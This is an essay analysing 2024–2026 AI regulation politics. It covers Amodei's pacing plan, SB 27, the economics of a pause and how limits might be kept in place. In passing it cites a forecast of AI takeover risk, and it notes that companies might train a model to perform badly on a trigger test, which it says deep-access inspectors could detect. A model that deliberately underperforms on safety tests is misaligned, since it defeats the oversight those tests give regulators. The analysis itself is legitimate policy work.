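It is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from money and how much from doubt about the danger, because either would lead legislators to pass cheap rules and reject expensive ones. When the evidence of danger improves, legislators who held back out of doubt should tighten the rules, while those who feared losing investment should still refuse.

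In 2024, even people who worried about AI had doubts about regulating it. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law could easily have missed them. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency. European negotiators had much less AI investment to protect, yet they never seriously considered a power to order shutdowns. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. Doubts about regulation therefore seem to explain the veto of SB 1047 better than financial interests do.

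By the autumn of 2026 the evidence was much stronger, and governments had responded to some of it with audits in Illinois and the order against Fable. But they still refused to limit the pace of development. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that the day after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that he opposed a moratorium, warned about China and left safety to the companies. These objections would still apply even if Johnson fully accepted the danger.

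David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had helped start the debate, was "orchestrated". Some doubt about the danger therefore remained, but rivalry and growth explain more of the refusal in 2026 than of the veto in 2024. People also find it easier to doubt a danger when believing in it would be expensive.

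### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for several powers over training. Companies would have to assess the risk of a model when they start training it or using it internally. A government agency, or testers it licensed, could block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, says the combination is close to a licence to train and received less attention than Amodei's proposal for a waiting period.

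Amodei had considered two ways to set the pace, a cap on the computing companies use for research and a block on models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the threshold, because a company can earn permission to continue by making its model safer. A cap would directly reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia and data-centre builders would share the cost, whereas a threshold would mainly hurt developers whose safeguards lagged behind their models' capabilities.

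Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

How much progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research, since staff can keep using the old one. If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 75-day wait loses 7.5 days of progress and a 14-day wait loses less than 1.5 days. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one quadruples it, the losses are about 37 days and 7 days. A wait would set a company back very little today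 and much more if AI began to improve itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants it to work. Most of that loss would fall on the leading company.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their listing price of $83 the week before, but on the morning of the announcement they were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85. Parekh reports that OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punish a delay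 of a few weeks.

Sacks's complaint that only big companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance applies to audits and risk assessments, but not to the waiting period, because a small company that isn't advancing the frontier wouldn't have to wait. He made a better point in October about a bill Anthropic had drafted, which treated any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. He predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

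A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million hours on an H100 chip. At $2.50 an hour, that costs around $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and the price keeps falling. A threshold based on a company's revenue or research spending would avoid this problem.

### A ban, a budget for computing and a bill in California

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. All frontier developers and their shareholders would lose from such a ban, along with chipmakers, builders and anyone who would have benefited from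 better models.

The public fund that Sanders proposed in June would also lose value, because the ban would remove much of the reason investors value AI companies so highly. If both became law, the government would pay households dividends from AI while trying to hold the industry back. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would leave companies more ways to grow.

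The most detailed plan for slowing American developers is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI development. It has four options:

- A temporary pause, in which companies would spend all their computing on serving customers.
- A split, in which at least 70 per cent of computing would serve outside customers and 25 per cent would go to safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable.
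- A lag, in which companies could use a model for AI research only nine months after they had finished training it.
- A cap on risk, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential disaster, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could use.

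The split would be much cheaper for companies than a ban because they could go on earning money from their chips. But if every developer moved that much computing to customers at once, prices would probably fall, which would help customers and reduce the companies' margins. Chipmakers would lose little at first. A company like OpenAI, which needs a better model to justify its next round of funding, would suffer more than one that could cover its expenses from current sales.

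Under the cap on risk, three companies at 1 per cent a month each would together produce about a 30 per cent chance of disaster a year. The AI Futures Project suggests such a high limit because, in its example, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A legislator who believed that estimate would have little need to consider tax revenue. Even the two profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would agree to slow down at that level of danger, at least with the illustrative numbers used earlier.

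California may be the first to vote on some of these ideas. On 8 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing used for frontier research and require a delay before a new model could help with that research. The limits would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the delay.

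In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope the bill could gain about a year, which they call quite optimistic. They belong to the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors. They also list its weaknesses. The bill exempts models below 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Independent checks of how companies use their computing would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but that share is also still blank.

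SB 27 is a much better test of the CSIS finding than the laws passed so far, because it would cost the companies a lot. California would also lose revenue if share prices fell.

### Why keeping a limit is harder than passing it

Restricting the training of new models costs the economy little in the first year, because companies are still learning to use existing ones, but the cost accumulates. If a pause held US growth at 2 per cent a year instead of 2.5 per cent, an economy that starts at $32 trillion would be about $2 trillion smaller after ten years than it would have been without the pause.

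| Year of the pause | Income forgone that year | Per resident | Federal revenue forgone that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 billion | $470 | $27 billion |
| 4 | $680 billion | $2,000 | $116 billion |
| 8 | $1.5 trillion | $4,400 | $254 billion |
| 10 | $2.0 trillion | $5,700 | $332 billion |

The loss in the tenth year is twelve times the loss in the first, and the ten-year total is about $10 trillion, though the danger that the pause prevents each year may not have changed.

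How much the temptation to end the pause grows with these losses depends on how much of them ending it would recover. If growth only returned to 2.5 per cent, a government would gain the same half a point of growth by lifting the pause in year eight as in year one. If companies could quickly train the models they had missed, using better chips and algorithms developed during the pause, the economy might recover most of the gap within a few years. Repeal in year eight would then be worth up to $1.5 trillion a year, but it would also be more dangerous because progress would be sudden. The AI Futures Project sees this risk in international agreements, because if one collapsed, large amounts of unused computing power could produce a very fast takeoff.

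A successful limit also makes it hard to learn whether it was necessary. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that unrestricted AI carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year or none. After six years with no limit and no disaster, that person should lower the probability that unrestricted AI is dangerous from 50 to about 35 per cent. If a limit had prevented any disaster during those years, the probability should stay at 50 per cent, because there would have been no disaster whether or not unrestricted AI was dangerous. Voters are unlikely to make this distinction, and opponents of the limit will have a strong incentive to obscure it.

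Research during a pause could supply the missing evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If companies had to publish what they found, their findings could keep reminding people why the pause existed. The findings could equally show that the danger was smaller than people had feared, which would be a good reason to end the pause.

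Better algorithms can weaken a limit even if nobody repeals it. If the number of operations needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations could match today's 10²⁶ models in a little over two years. Lifland and colleagues think this already undermines SB 27, since a newly trained model below its threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

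Foreign developers would advance too. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. After that, a purely American limit would be much harder to defend.

A new government can always reverse a restriction. In 12 of the 14 US national elections from 2000 to 2026, the presidency, the House or the Senate changed parties. A ten-year limit would have to survive five national elections.

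### Devices for holding a limit in place

A statute should outlast an executive order, because the House, the Senate and usually the president must all agree to repeal it. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban the following January. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement until investors completed a deal a year later. Waivers can also weaken a statute. The proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, creating a mechanism for broad deregulation, according to the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

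One remedy is to have more than one government enforce the limit. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, with US states free to go further in most areas. If California and New York had their own limits, companies would still be bound by them when a president ignored the federal one. But a hostile administration could challenge the state limits in court, and Trump has already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

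Triggers fixed in advance would spare legislators from voting for each painful step. A law could lower the limit on operations by two-thirds every year to keep up with better algorithms, unless Congress voted otherwise. It could also specify what evidence of safety would end the restriction, which would give companies a reason to produce that evidence.

Congress has a mixed record with automatic rules. In 1985 it set yearly targets for the budget deficit, with automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. It loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when the cuts had become too large for either party to accept. Small, regular steps would probably last longer than one drastic measure that takes effect in a crisis. Companies would try to game whatever test triggered a restriction, for instance by training a model to perform badly on it. The AI Futures Project thinks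 inspectors with deep access could detect that.

Governments sometimes pay companies to accept a ban. In 2020 Germany agreed to give two power companies, RWE and LEAG, €4.35 billion for closing their lignite plants by 2038, and the companies gave up their right to sue. Fully compensating AI investors would cost far more. If a pause cut the values of OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) by 40 per cent, their shareholders would lose about $940 billion, or a sixth of annual US federal revenue. Voters would reasonably object to covering the losses of people who had invested in a dangerous product.

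Letting companies keep selling their existing models is a cheaper form of compensation, and it might last longer. A leading developer would have reason to defend the limit because it would protect the company from competition, which critics call regulatory capture. The limit is less likely to disappear after an election if a rich company defends it. On a smaller scale, the auditors and licensed testers in Amodei's plan would also have reason to defend it, since they would lose their business if Congress repealed it.

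Fees from developers can protect a regulator from annual budget fights, but not from its own leaders. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators could not cut off its funding. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In 2025 Trump's acting director halted most of the bureau's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. An AI regulator with its own income would be vulnerable to the same actions, but its inspectors inside the companies would be hard to remove without anyone noticing.

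A matching foreign limit does the most to reduce what a government gains by repealing its own. If China would resume training as soon as the United States did, an American president who lifted the restriction would restart the race rather than gain an easy lead. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to provide about a year of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years and perhaps decades. But a country can also leave an agreement. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, by giving six months' notice. The American lead over China in frontier AI is also roughly six months.
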